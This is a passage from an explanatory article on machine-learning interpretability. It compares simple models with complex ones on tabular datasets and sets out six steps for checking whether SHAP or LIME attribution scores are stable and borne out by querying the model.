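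On tabular data, readable models can be almost as accurate as more complex ones. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, a logistic regression was 84% accurate on COMPAS, the same as the neural network and slightly better than two kinds of tree model. On the German loan data it reached 74%, while the others ranged from 69% to 75%. Most of those differences could be chance, because there were only 200 test cases. These results give a lender no good reason to choose a model that it then has to explain with SHAP.

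The case is weaker for photographs and long texts, where a weighted sum of pixels or words usually performs much worse. Even a linear model becomes hard to read with hundreds of correlated columns. Training a simple model to imitate the whole of a complex one is sometimes a useful compromise. Galinkin describes an experiment in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident. LIME's scores for single reviews didn't help them, but the coefficients of a linear model trained on the language model's predictions did. Like any surrogate, though, such a linear model can be wrong about individual cases.

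### How to check a score before using it

These steps suit a user who can query the model but can't replace it:

1. **State the question.** "Would €4,000 more income have changed the refusal?" needs two runs of the model and no attributions. "Which of these 50 columns deserve a closer look?" is a better use for scores. Writing the question down also determines whether the user needs a slope or a comparison with a baseline.

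2. **Rerun with new seeds.** Five runs give ten pairs to compare. For SHAP, draw new background rows each time as well as new feature subsets. Replacing the background data with a few cluster averages makes the runs agree better, but Hwang and colleagues found that the resulting rankings often differed from those based on the full data.

3. **Explain near neighbours.** Pick real records close to the one in question, or make small, realistic changes to it, and keep only those with nearly the same output. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* recommends realistic neighbours because unrealistic ones make explanations look less robust than they are. As in Patel's experiment, compare the changes in the scores with the differences between reruns.

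4. **Vary the baseline.** Compare the applicant with all applicants, with those the lender approved and with those near the threshold. If the sign of a score changes, as it did for income, report the score only together with the comparison behind it. For LIME, vary the bandwidth too.

5. **Report the spread.** Give the range of each score and the number of runs in which the feature reached the top three. An average distance between runs isn't enough. On one credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found almost no large differences by distance, while the top three features changed substantially in 10–65% of comparisons, depending on the model and sampling method. Five runs are still a small sample, but a feature that belongs in the top three only half the time has just a 3% chance of appearing there in all five.

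6. **Check the claim by querying the model.** Change the feature, keep the rest of the input plausible, and see whether the output moves as the score suggests. For a suspected shortcut, copy the test that Adebayo and colleagues used to confirm their planted faults: add the hospital tag to 100 X-rays that the model assigns to other classes, and count how many switch. This works on any model, and the count is easy to understand. If few of them switch, drop the claim that the model relies on the tag, even if every run gave the tag a high score.
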